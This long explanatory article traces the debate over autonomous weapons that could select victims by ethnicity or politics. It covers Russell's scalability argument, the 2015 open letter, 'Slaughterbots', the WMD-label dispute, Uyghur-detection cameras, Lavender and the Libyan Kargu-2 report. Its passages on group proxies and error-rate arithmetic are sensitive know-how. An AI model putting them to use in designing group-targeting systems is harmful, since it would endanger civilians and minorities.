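# Autonomous weapons that target ethnic or political groups

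## How the warning took shape, 2013 to 2017

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2015, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, have warned that a few people could use very large numbers of these weapons to kill everyone of a given ethnicity, religion or political view. The warning is part of a longer dispute among governments, campaigners and engineers over whether to ban autonomous weapons, limit them or leave them to the existing law of war.

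The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches a video link, chooses whom or what to hit, and fires. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets using a target profile, the set of sensor readings or data that will make it treat something as a target. The person who launches the weapon gives it this profile beforehand and may never learn which people fitted it. Russell explains the idea through chess software in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology that looks back on his years in the debate. A programmer writes the program and starts it, and the program then chooses its own moves in positions nobody has seen before. It doesn't need awareness or malice to do so. Russell is concerned with anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which attack people, and not with antimissile systems, which also act autonomously but shoot at missiles.

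States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Members of this 1980 treaty can add protocols against weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. One such protocol, from 1995, outlaws lasers designed to blind. By 2017 the treaty had 125 member states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to McDonald's *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones* (2017). The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up a proposal.

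### From accidents to deliberate killing

Campaigners first worried about mistakes. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch, which investigates atrocities around the world, emailed Russell to ask for support in a new campaign against "killer robots". It wrote that a robot might mistake children with toy guns for armed fighters, and that robots would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from shooting civilians. The toy-gun example concerns the rule of distinction, under which armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A UN report of the same year raised a similar fear. Russell was confused by the request at first, but he proposed that computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct that forbade them to design algorithms able to decide to kill people.

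Fear of accidents helped put autonomous weapons on the CCW's agenda, but Russell came to think the focus on accidents was "a strategic mistake", because better engineering could answer the concern. The American and British delegations in Geneva argued that automated target identification could make attacks faster and more precise, and so spare civilians. Russell thought in retrospect that machines were probably not good enough at recognising legitimate targets in 2015, but that they had improved since. He saw the weakness of the delegations' argument in its assumption that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones, against the same targets and in the same kinds of places.

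He had already attacked that assumption in an article for the World Economic Forum, *Robots in war* (2016), comparing it to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they had once thrown spears. He also found it inconsistent for the roboticist Ron Arkin and others to argue that robots would fight more lawfully than humans. Their argument assumed both that well-trained soldiers break the rules of war so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorist groups would never use robots to break those rules.

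If Russell is right, better recognition does not remove the danger and may increase it. A machine that never mistakes a toy gun for a rifle can make the kind of distinctions its owner would need to target some civilians and spare others.

### The scalability argument

Russell put a different case to the CCW in 2015, when its members invited him to Geneva as an AI expert to explain autonomy, judge whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh their merits. He found the campaigners oddly cautious about feasibility. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners suggested the weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". He doubted that moral appeals would move governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he tried to show them that a ban would serve their own security.

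The core of that case is what he calls scalability, which he explained most fully in *Robots in war*. A weapon is scalable if its owner can do more harm simply by having more of it. Nuclear bombs are scalable, but Kalashnikov rifles are not, because a million rifles can kill on a vast scale only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something close to a whole nation-state to support them. Remotely piloted drones have a similar limit, since large numbers of them require large numbers of pilots. Autonomy removes that limit, because a million autonomous weapons need only a few people to acquire and program them, with no pilots, medics or support staff.

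In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell said that if machines make the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same step as often as the company likes, and the company can buy more hardware when needed.

In his best-known scenario, which he labels speculative, a flying weapon smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill one person at close range. Factories might eventually make such weapons very cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. He calls the result a weapon of mass destruction, a term the United Nations defined in 1948 to cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological arms and anything of comparable effect.

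If the premise holds, power would shift from states towards terrorists, criminal organisations and other non-state actors, who have money but no armies. Repression would also become easier, because the weapons would be "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy". Rulers have so far needed many willing people to carry out a massacre, some of whom may refuse or warn the victims, but with autonomous weapons they would need very few.

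A swarm, meaning many drones that coordinate toward a shared objective, could kill about as many people as a nuclear bomb while sparing everyone who doesn't fit the target profile. Russell's examples of targets in the Issues in Science and Technology essay are all the males aged between 12 and 60 in a city, or all the members of an ethnic or religious group. Such an attack would leave buildings standing and produce no radiation. It could also grow gradually, from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, with no point at which the rest of the world would be bound to notice a catastrophe.

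Russell himself acknowledged one limit of the argument. He told Crowder that someone with only a few dozen of these weapons might as well use human pilots, who would do the job better for the time being, and that autonomy becomes necessary only at around tens of thousands. A small group could therefore become a mass threat only by buying large quantities from a mass manufacturer, which is why Russell thinks a treaty could work even though it would not stop every amateur. In his view, the Chemical Weapons Convention succeeds by keeping large quantities off the market. The argument is also limited because scalability concerns only numbers, and whether a machine can tell who belongs to an ethnic or religious group is a separate empirical question.

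The split in his 2015 audience surprised Russell. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted, but the Americans and British were not. Russell suspects that the Americans and British wanted to stay ahead of any rival that might develop autonomous weapons. He answers with an American precedent. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass extermination. President Nixon later concluded that biological weapons would make the United States less secure, and he renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same.

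### The open letter of July 2015

AI researchers made the claim about ethnic groups public in an open letter released on 28 July 2015, at the opening of a major AI conference. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its first example of such a weapon is an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet "certain pre-defined criteria". Its definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

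The signatories mention ethnicity twice, first when they describe how the weapons would spread. If one major military power pressed ahead, others would follow, and because the weapons need no rare or costly materials, every significant power would mass-produce them. The weapons would then reach the black market and, from there, terrorists, dictators who want tighter control of their people, and "warlords wishing to perpetrate ethnic cleansing". In the next sentence, the signatories list tasks for which they think autonomous weapons are ideal, including assassination, subduing populations and "selectively killing a particular ethnic group". They refer to political targets only by implication, when they mention dictators and assassination.

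All this takes up a few lines of a one-page appeal. The signatories assert that the weapons would suit ethnic killing but do not explain how a machine would recognise its victims. The letter also does not contain the scalability argument in its later form. The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", meaning cheap and everywhere. Six months later, Russell used the Kalashnikov to make nearly the opposite point, as the standard example of a weapon that does not scale. The two uses are compatible but describe different dangers. Cheap rifles let many people each kill on a small scale, whereas Russell worries that a few people could kill on the scale of an army.

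Reports of how many people signed the letter differ mainly because the list stayed open. An early copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the coalition of non-governmental organisations campaigning for a ban, lists 20,171 names: 2,981 researchers in AI and robotics and 17,190 others. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2016 Russell reported over 3,000 researchers and another 17,000 people. By 2022 his figures were 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and in May 2026 the counter on the institute's page showed 34,378. The signatures show that a large part of the field wanted a ban, but they are weaker evidence for any single sentence in the letter, including the one about ethnic groups.

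### "Slaughterbots"

Two years later Russell concluded that he and his allies were failing to get the point across. A very senior official at the US Defense Department had assured him that autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never been worried about that, and he thought a short film would clear up the misunderstanding. He wrote a one-page outline, little of which survived. The production company, Space Digital, developed the script and came up with its central device, a sales presentation. The Future of Life Institute paid for the work. The film, "Slaughterbots", came out in November 2017. It runs just under eight minutes, and its drones are entirely computer-generated.

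*Slaughterbots* opens with the head of a fictional arms company showing a live audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, quotes his claim that a $25 million order now buys "enough to kill half a city, the bad half", and that nuclear weapons are obsolete. He never says what makes that half bad, which leaves the customer to decide. When he plays footage of the drones killing people, he asks the audience to trust him that the victims are all bad guys, a line that the film site Labocine highlights.

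In the rest of the film, unknown attackers use drones to kill members of the US Congress and then university students in several countries, targeting both groups for their politics. Weber describes the students as leftists involved with an anti-corruption organisation and says the attackers find them through their social media profiles. Common Dreams (2017) describes both the lawmakers and the students as human rights advocates.

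Ethnicity has a much smaller place in the film. TheTVDB's *Slaughterbots* (2021) reproduces a synopsis from the film's 2019 run on the DUST channel, which gives the profile the drones need as "age, sex, fitness, uniform, and ethnicity". The wording probably comes from the sales pitch, since the line about nuclear weapons appears beside it. Ethnicity is the last item in this list of product features, and accounts of the film mention no victim chosen on that basis. The students leave a trail of data that identifies them individually, so the drones need only match faces to a list. Killing an ethnic group would require sorting strangers into members and non-members, and the film does not show how. It therefore dramatises the warning about political groups, and the warning about ethnic groups comes from the open letter and what Russell has written since.

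The film was first screened in Geneva that November, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held alongside the CCW's first formal talks on autonomous weapons. The talks took place in the Group of Governmental Experts, which works on possible rules for these weapons. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. That was close to the estimate that Human Rights Watch and the Nobel laureates had once given. Russell told Crowder a few weeks later that a wartime crash programme could probably produce something like the film's weapons in less than two years. Both figures were guesses, but Russell gave a reason for his, which was that the remaining work was engineering and no longer required research breakthroughs. The Campaign's *Report on Activities* (2018) records that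 the delegates agreed to continue the talks.

Outside the conference, the film had the effect Russell had hoped for. It drew more than two million views within days, and by 2021 the Future of Life Institute's *Press Materials* put the total at over 70 million. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI mistook the film's fictional sales presentation for a real one. When the institute released a sequel, its *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) described the weapons as a tool for "scalable violence against a specific group, individual, or population", again emphasizing violence against groups.

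Others thought the film overblown, including the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who disputed within weeks that such drones could become weapons of mass destruction. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*, a 2017 exchange between two British academics, Lee objected that selective killing on a mass scale would be too expensive for terrorists and most armies. He added that it would be unnecessary, since killers in Rwanda in 1994 murdered 850,000 people in three months, mainly with machetes and garden tools. Steve Wright, the other academic, agreed that small arms would remain the main instruments of political violence for some time, but found it easy to imagine how people might use such drones in a sectarian or ethnic conflict.

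Rwanda does show that genocide needs no advanced technology. But killing at that pace with hand tools required a great many killers, and Russell expects autonomy to remove that need. Lee's point about cost is harder to judge because he gave no figures, and the film's $25 million figure comes from its scriptwriter.

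## Are they weapons of mass destruction? The dispute since 2017

Russell's claim that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction (WMD) is partly a forecast about what armies and terrorists will do and partly a claim about what the term covers. His best-known critic, Paul Scharre, criticized the forecast. The argument over the term came later, mostly from Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone swarms and WMD terrorism who agrees with Russell.

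### What the term covers

The United Nations adopted its definition of weapons of mass destruction in 1948, in the first resolution of the Commission for Conventional Armaments. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979), the definition covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list. In a 2017 resolution, the UN General Assembly repeated the test of comparable destructive effect and declared that it was determined to stop new weapons of this kind from emerging.

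The test concerns how much a weapon destroys, regardless of how it finds its victims, how many people operate it or who dies. It doesn't specify how much destruction is enough, and the listed weapons differ enormously in this respect. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force, Kallenborn recalls that an assassin killed Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident, with a single pellet of ricin. He argues that a handgun would count as a weapon of mass destruction if that were the standard for comparison. This argument is a little hasty, since the commission presumably had in mind what such weapons do at their worst, but he is right that the wording sets no threshold.

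Other definitions are looser. Kallenborn cites a review by Seth Carus that found 20 definitions inside the US government alone. Some are based on the type of weapon and some on its effects, and the broadest includes cyberattacks that cause mass disruption. US criminal law counts ordinary bombs and grenades as weapons of mass destruction. Federal prosecutors used that law in 2013 to charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose pressure-cooker bombs had killed three people. A single drone carrying a bomb already qualifies by that standard, so the classification is open to dispute only under the UN definition or one close to it.

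Classifying swarms as WMD would have limited legal effect. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may put WMD without defining the term, so both would apply to swarms, as Kallenborn notes in a 2020 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Neither treaty would prohibit a government from building a swarm or flying it over a city. Chemical and biological weapons are illegal because each has its own convention, and states would have to write one for swarms. The Security Council would also have to amend Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, to cover swarms.

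The political effect might be larger. Kallenborn cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people. He wants other governments to debate whether a swarm attack on civilians should also be grounds for intervention.

### Scharre's four assumptions

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, had led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban. He argued that it rests on four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as WMD, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can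 mount large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The engineer Robert J. Marks, who shares his view, quotes the core of the essay in Mind Matters (2018).

Russell and the Future of Life Institute's Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied point by point in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable WMD, and they called the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "at best, wishful thinking". Russell explained his position more fully in a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast with Kallenborn, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects*.

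Russell argues that an army that buys a couple of hundred thousand small autonomous drones for ordinary fighting has a WMD even if no government set out to build one, because it could launch them all at a city or an ethnic group. He noted that a Turkish company, STM, was already advertising a drone with autonomous attack and face recognition. The war in Ukraine has since shown that small drones can be produced in more than sufficient numbers. President Zelensky said in October 2024 that his country could make four million drones a year. Most of the drones in that war have human pilots, though, so they lack the autonomy that worries Russell. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre himself reports that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed to have fielded a drone that had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Nobody had confirmed the claim independently, but he had no doubt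 that the technology existed. Governments do mass-produce small lethal drones, but they don't build them as weapons of mass destruction, so Scharre has been right so far about that part of the assumption.

Scharre was most scornful of the film on the subject of defences, writing that every military technology has a countermeasure and that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat its drones. A critic in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, added that people under bombardment adapt quickly and would spend more time indoors. Writing for Lawfare, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver was less confident and called the defence of cities a "hard research problem", partly because police can't carry classified military equipment in their cars.

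The evidence partly supports each of them. In January 2018 a Syrian rebel group sent 13 drones made of plywood and tape against two Russian bases. The Russians said they had stopped every one, the rebels said they had destroyed an expensive missile launcher, and Kallenborn could find no independent confirmation of the rebels' claim. That December, two drones grounded flights at London's Gatwick airport for 30 hours. In Ukraine both armies have hung netting over miles of road, a larger version of Scharre's chicken wire, and both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. These measures help, but drones still kill people there. Kallenborn pointed out in the podcast that better jamming also gives armies more reason to build drones that choose their own targets, because those need no radio link. Jamming, one of the main defences against today's drones, would therefore do much less against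 the ones Russell fears.

Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade autonomous weapons away from terrorists, but accepted that nothing would stop them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell answered in 2021 that 75 million Kalashnikovs are in private hands, and that it was "completely naive" to expect mass-produced swarms to stay with disciplined Western armies. Kallenborn expected simple quadcopters to spread, but not the most complex swarms. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. It had perhaps a billion dollars but apparently failed to make botulinum toxin, since a member who fell into a vat of the supposed toxin was unharmed.

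Russell reasonably replied that Aum had to make its own weapons because no company sells biological ones, whereas companies already sell autonomous weapons. His point depends on what arms makers go on to sell and in what quantities. So far the evidence for leakage comes mainly from cheap drones that armed groups bought or built themselves, such as the hundreds the Islamic State flew during the battle of Mosul.

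Scharre's doubt about large coordinated attacks has held up best. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that non-state groups would launch bigger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarming, but he thought the attacks were unlikely to be large enough to count as WMD. Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 used only 117 drones, yet a state security service took about a year and a half to prepare it and, by Zelensky's account, every drone had its own operator. Kallenborn thought that one operator per attack drone would be unworkable for a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands.

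In the same closing piece, Scharre observed that the two sides agree on what the technology can feasibly do. He attributed their disagreement to politics, sociology and the way institutions respond to new inventions as much as to engineering. That seems right, and it explains why neither side has been able to win the dispute with a demonstration.

His list fits the film, in which unknown attackers get hold of military weapons and use them on a country that ought to be able to defend itself, but it leaves out a government that wants to kill a minority inside its own borders. Such a government would not need weapons to leak or terrorists to be competent, and it would control the police, the airspace and most of the defences. Of the four assumptions, only mass production would matter much to it, and events have supported Russell on quantity. Kallenborn warns that some states will build such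 swarms whatever others decide. Many states have been willing to ignore civilian deaths, he argues, and Iraq once sought to cause them because a terrified population is less of a threat to its rulers.

### Kallenborn's case for the label

Kallenborn would classify a drone swarm as a WMD only if it is armed and both moves and chooses its targets without human control. The drones must also communicate and adjust to one another. He would not count a thousand drones that each follow a preset plan, which he calls "drones en masse".

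He thought nobody could settle the argument over definitions, so he asked why people treat WMD as special. He found three reasons: the amount of harm, the moral objection that such weapons cannot spare civilians, and the unusual ways they kill, such as disease or radiation.

Kallenborn argues that a swarm meets the standard for harm because its owner can pass any casualty threshold by adding drones. The main limit is the software that coordinates them, which was improving fast. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 two years later, both in unarmed displays. Kallenborn admitted that no true swarm appeared to have attacked anyone yet, so the lethality of one was unknown, and he expected it to be lower than that of traditional WMD. His *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020) used 1,000 armed drones as a rule of thumb and called for modelling to find a less arbitrary figure.

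Kallenborn's moral case is that a swarm cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. It would have to distinguish a rake from a rifle through smoke and rain, then work out whether the man with the rifle was a soldier or a farmer, and whether a soldier was too badly hurt to be a lawful target. One drone's mistake can also spread to the rest of the swarm. The roboticist Ron Arkin argues that robots may eventually do better than people at this, since they have no fear and can risk holding their fire. Kallenborn replied that military robots are valuable and armies will not want to lose them, and that a lack of emotion does not help a machine unless it has something close to human judgement. But he was describing the technology of 2020, and he accepted that later advances might change the answer.

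On method of killing, swarms fail his test, as he says himself. They use ordinary explosives and bullets.

One can object that enough of any weapon will pass any threshold. Kallenborn's own example, 10,000 drones carrying large bombs and missiles, would be devastating mainly because of the bombs. The best reply is Russell's earlier point that a few people can't fire a million rifles. This distinguishes swarms from artillery, but it shifts the argument from destructive effect, on which the UN definition is based, to how few people are needed to cause it.

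Other critics told Kallenborn that only nuclear weapons are real WMD, but the 1948 definition also includes chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn concedes that no swarm would match the largest hydrogen bombs, though he thinks a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell had met people who use the term only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and he suspected that the legal consequences of widening it put them off.

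Many scholars would rather drop the term. They argue that it lumps together weapons of very different power, and that this helped the Bush administration win support for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, because the public heard "weapons of mass destruction" and thought of nuclear bombs. Kallenborn answers that the alternatives also lump weapons together, and that a list of types includes no criteria for adding new ones. He also argues that the Syria poll disproves the worry about Iraq, since support for intervention jumped even though the question named chemical weapons. That inference is weak, because by 2012 Americans had heard politicians call chemical weapons WMD for a decade.

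He has a stronger case when he says that arms control has worked better for these weapons than for others. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty. But each of the successful treaties covers one kind of weapon, so it's unclear how much the umbrella term contributed.

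### Does it matter who is killed?

Scharre described the drones in the film as "actually fairly discriminate". Kallenborn rests half his case on the claim that swarms cannot discriminate, and Russell calls them "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". The three appear to disagree because they are talking about different abilities. Scharre means that the weapon hits the person its user wants to hit. Kallenborn means the legal rule of distinction, which depends on whether that person is a lawful target. A swarm that killed every male aged 12 to 60 in a city and nobody else would be extremely precise in Scharre's sense, but it would break the rule of distinction with nearly every shot. It would not need to tell whether the farmer with the rifle was a soldier, because its user would not care.

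If machines learned to tell soldiers from civilians, Kallenborn's moral reason for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction would no longer hold. Yet such a swarm could still kill just as many people, and its owner could use the new ability to target civilians. Russell avoids this problem because he considers the emphasis on accuracy, by both supporters and opponents of the weapons, "misguided".

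Under the 1948 definition, it doesn't matter how an attacker chooses the victims. A hundred thousand deaths are the same destructive effect whether or not the victims were chosen for their religion. A selective weapon can also qualify if "mass destruction" implies indiscriminate killing. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Kallenborn quotes, thinks a WMD is by its nature "geared to violation of the principle of discrimination", and a deliberate massacre of civilians violates that principle at least as plainly as drifting gas does.

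Killing people for the group they belong to is a separate wrong, and the law treats it as one. If the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part, the crime is genocide, whatever weapon they use. The genocide treaty leaves out political groups, though the mass murder of political opponents can still be a crime against humanity. Whether an attack is genocide is a different question from whether the weapon is a WMD. A few dozen drones that wiped out an isolated people of 500 could be instruments of genocide while falling far short of the UN test for a WMD, and a swarm that killed half a city at random could meet the test without any genocidal intent.

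Russell's observation that a swarm leaves property intact is weak evidence against the label, because nerve gas and anthrax also leave buildings standing and the 1948 list includes both kinds of weapon. He also suggested in the podcast that a large swarm could control a city the size of New York by killing a small, selected fraction of people and then staying in place as a threat to the rest. He considers this an impact on the same scale. It may be, but this case is harder to fit under the label because it is coercion, and with few dead it would satisfy only the loosest American definitions.

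Selectivity matters more for whether anyone would use the weapon. Kallenborn thinks armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they couldn't control them, since the wind might carry the agent back over their own troops. Nuclear weapons ruin the place an attacker may want to occupy, and Russell regards an intact city under the attacker's control as one of the ideal outcomes of war. A weapon that spares the attacker's own people and the factories removes both reasons for restraint. Because these reasons are selfish, they can restrain even rulers who ignore moral objections. They may be among the few restraints left in a city where the intended victims live next door to the killers' supporters.

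Russell's point about gradual escalation, with no obvious line to cross, is also relevant here. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* similarly argues that such weapons may have "a much lower threshold for first use" than other WMD. The first ten drone killings in a war might be mistaken for ordinary crime, unlike the first nuclear explosion.

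Swarms are also hard to classify because they can be any size. Kallenborn recognized that a treaty limit of 1,000 drones would encourage somebody to build a swarm of 999, but he thought the limit would still be worth having if it prevented swarms of 10,000. He gave only two extreme examples when considering whether other countries should step in. An attack by 10,000 drones on civilians might justify military intervention, and an attack by two drones on an army base in wartime probably would not. A government that killed members of a minority a few dozen at a time would fall between these cases and could continue for a long time.

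## Selecting people by group: the evidence from 2018 to 2026

The arguments about scale and about weapons of mass destruction both assume that a machine could identify members of the group its owner wants to kill. No sensor detects membership of a religion or a party, so the target profile would have to use a measurable proxy.

### What could stand in for a group

A weapon has the least to do when it works from a list of named people, because a census office, a political party or an intelligence service has already decided who belongs to the group. The weapon only has to recognise individuals, as the drones in "Slaughterbots" do with the students.

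Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, a Future of Life Institute article, warns of weapons that select people by "perceived age, gender, race, ethnicity or religious dress". "Perceived" is the right word, because a camera records features and clothing, while ethnicity also involves descent, language and what people call themselves. How well appearance matches ethnicity varies widely. A turban is a fair sign that a man in Punjab is a Sikh, but Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda shared a language and often married one another, and many could not tell a stranger's group by looking.

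The attacker could also use a proxy, which is a trait that tends to go with group membership, such as living in a certain district or following certain accounts online. This would target everyone with that trait, including people outside the group.

Political views cannot be reliably inferred from appearance. People who look alike can hold different views, and a person's views can change while their appearance stays the same. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2021 that software could tell a liberal from a conservative in 72 percent of paired photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That accuracy is far too low to identify dissidents in a crowd. Selecting people by their politics requires data about them, such as membership rolls, donations, posts or informers' reports. A government usually holds far more of this data than a terrorist group does.

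### Cameras that flag Uyghurs

The best-documented software for sorting strangers by ethnicity comes from China, where the authorities have detained Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in large numbers. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the surveillance-industry research group IPVM, describes a confidential test report dated 8 January 2018 that IPVM found on the website of the technology company Huawei. Huawei had tested face-recognition software from another Chinese firm, Megvii, on its own video system. The testers listed "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and recorded that it passed. According to the *Washington Post* story excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the system could estimate the age, sex and ethnicity of each person in a crowd and trigger an alarm when it detected a Uyghur face.

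Other companies sold similar products. IPVM had identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used Uyghur detection, and reported that the country's three largest security camera makers, Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview, all offered it. In testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) called government tenders that required the feature "commonplace".

Huawei replied that the document was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and deleted it. A week later, the company added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said its products were not designed to "target or label ethnic groups" but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the story "purely slander".

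The general denials seem inconsistent with a test report that names the function. Huawei's narrower claim may still be true, since the police departments IPVM found could have been using other companies' software. The pass mark does not show how often the alarm was wrong. None of these systems was attached to a weapon, and police officers decided what to do when an alarm went off. But the 2015 open letter had only assumed that somebody would want machines to pick out an ethnic group, and by 2018 companies were testing software for customers who did.

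### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it listed up to 37,000 people (Fortune, 2024). It inferred membership from how closely a person's surveillance data resembled that of known militants, and it produced a list of names.

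Officers still approved each strike. They told +972 that they typically spent about "20 seconds" on a target, mainly to check that the person was male, although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked in error. According to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database, some of those marked had only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

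The army did not deny that Lavender existed but said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*. It described the system as a tool for managing intelligence. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, contrasts this account with the reported checks of under a minute. It suggests that trust in the machine, pressure to produce targets and fatigue could explain such short checks.

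As The Conversation noted, the reporting relies on six unnamed intelligence sources. The *Guardian* used the same six, so its story is not independent confirmation. If the sources are right, people authorised and carried out the attacks, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. It searched for members of armed organisations, whom the law of war often allows an army to attack, rather than selecting people by ethnicity. But a government could use the same method to search for members of a banned party, and a person who spends 20 seconds on each name is a weak safeguard.

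### Why errors would not stop an attacker

Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of a city of one million people, and software correctly flags 90 percent of the group's members and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90,000 of the 100,000 members and 45,000 of the 900,000 outsiders. A third of the people flagged would not belong to the group, because outsiders outnumber members nine to one. That share rises as the group gets smaller. If the group made up only 1 percent of the city, the same software would flag 9,000 members and 49,500 outsiders.

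No army that meant to obey the rule of distinction could use such software. Its errors would mean 45,000 deaths outside the group and 10,000 survivors within it, but neither would be a reason to call off the attack for someone who wants the group dead and does not care about anyone else. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that such a weapon needed to be only 90 percent reliable, "or even 50 percent would be fine". He was comparing the whole weapon with a self-driving car, not discussing the recognition of ethnicity, but the same reasoning applies. Software that found only half the members and made the same mistakes about outsiders would still flag 50,000 members, along with 45,000 others.

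This reasoning assumes that the attacker accepts those deaths. A ruler whose supporters live in the same city would kill tens of thousands of them, so poor accuracy would restore some of the self-interested restraint that a selective weapon is supposed to remove. Terrorists from outside have less reason to hesitate.

Real error rates also differ between ethnic groups. The most thorough public evidence concerns matching a face to a known person, which is the task involved in finding people on a list of names. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many of them confused two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training images cause much of the problem. The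 best algorithms now make far fewer mistakes overall than they did in 2019.

Jones lists both higher error rates for minorities and the deliberate targeting of groups among the dangers of autonomous weapons. These dangers can combine when an attacker who wants to kill members of an ethnic minority loads a list of specific people from it. If the weapon mistakes other members of the minority for people on the list, it still kills people the attacker wants to kill.

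### Autonomous attacks in the field

Reports that an autonomous weapon had hunted people in war first spread widely in 2021. They came from a few sentences in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), in which a UN panel described the 2020 retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" their convoys and fleeing troops. It attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with the operator, which it described as "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

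The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not say a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own targets. The word "or" in the panel's account leaves unclear which weapon hit whom, and a weapon that can attack without a data link may not have done so. The phrase "significant casualties" seems, in context, to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems. In the press coverage that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Kallenborn thought the panel's wording "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could operate autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was", and noted that rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle.

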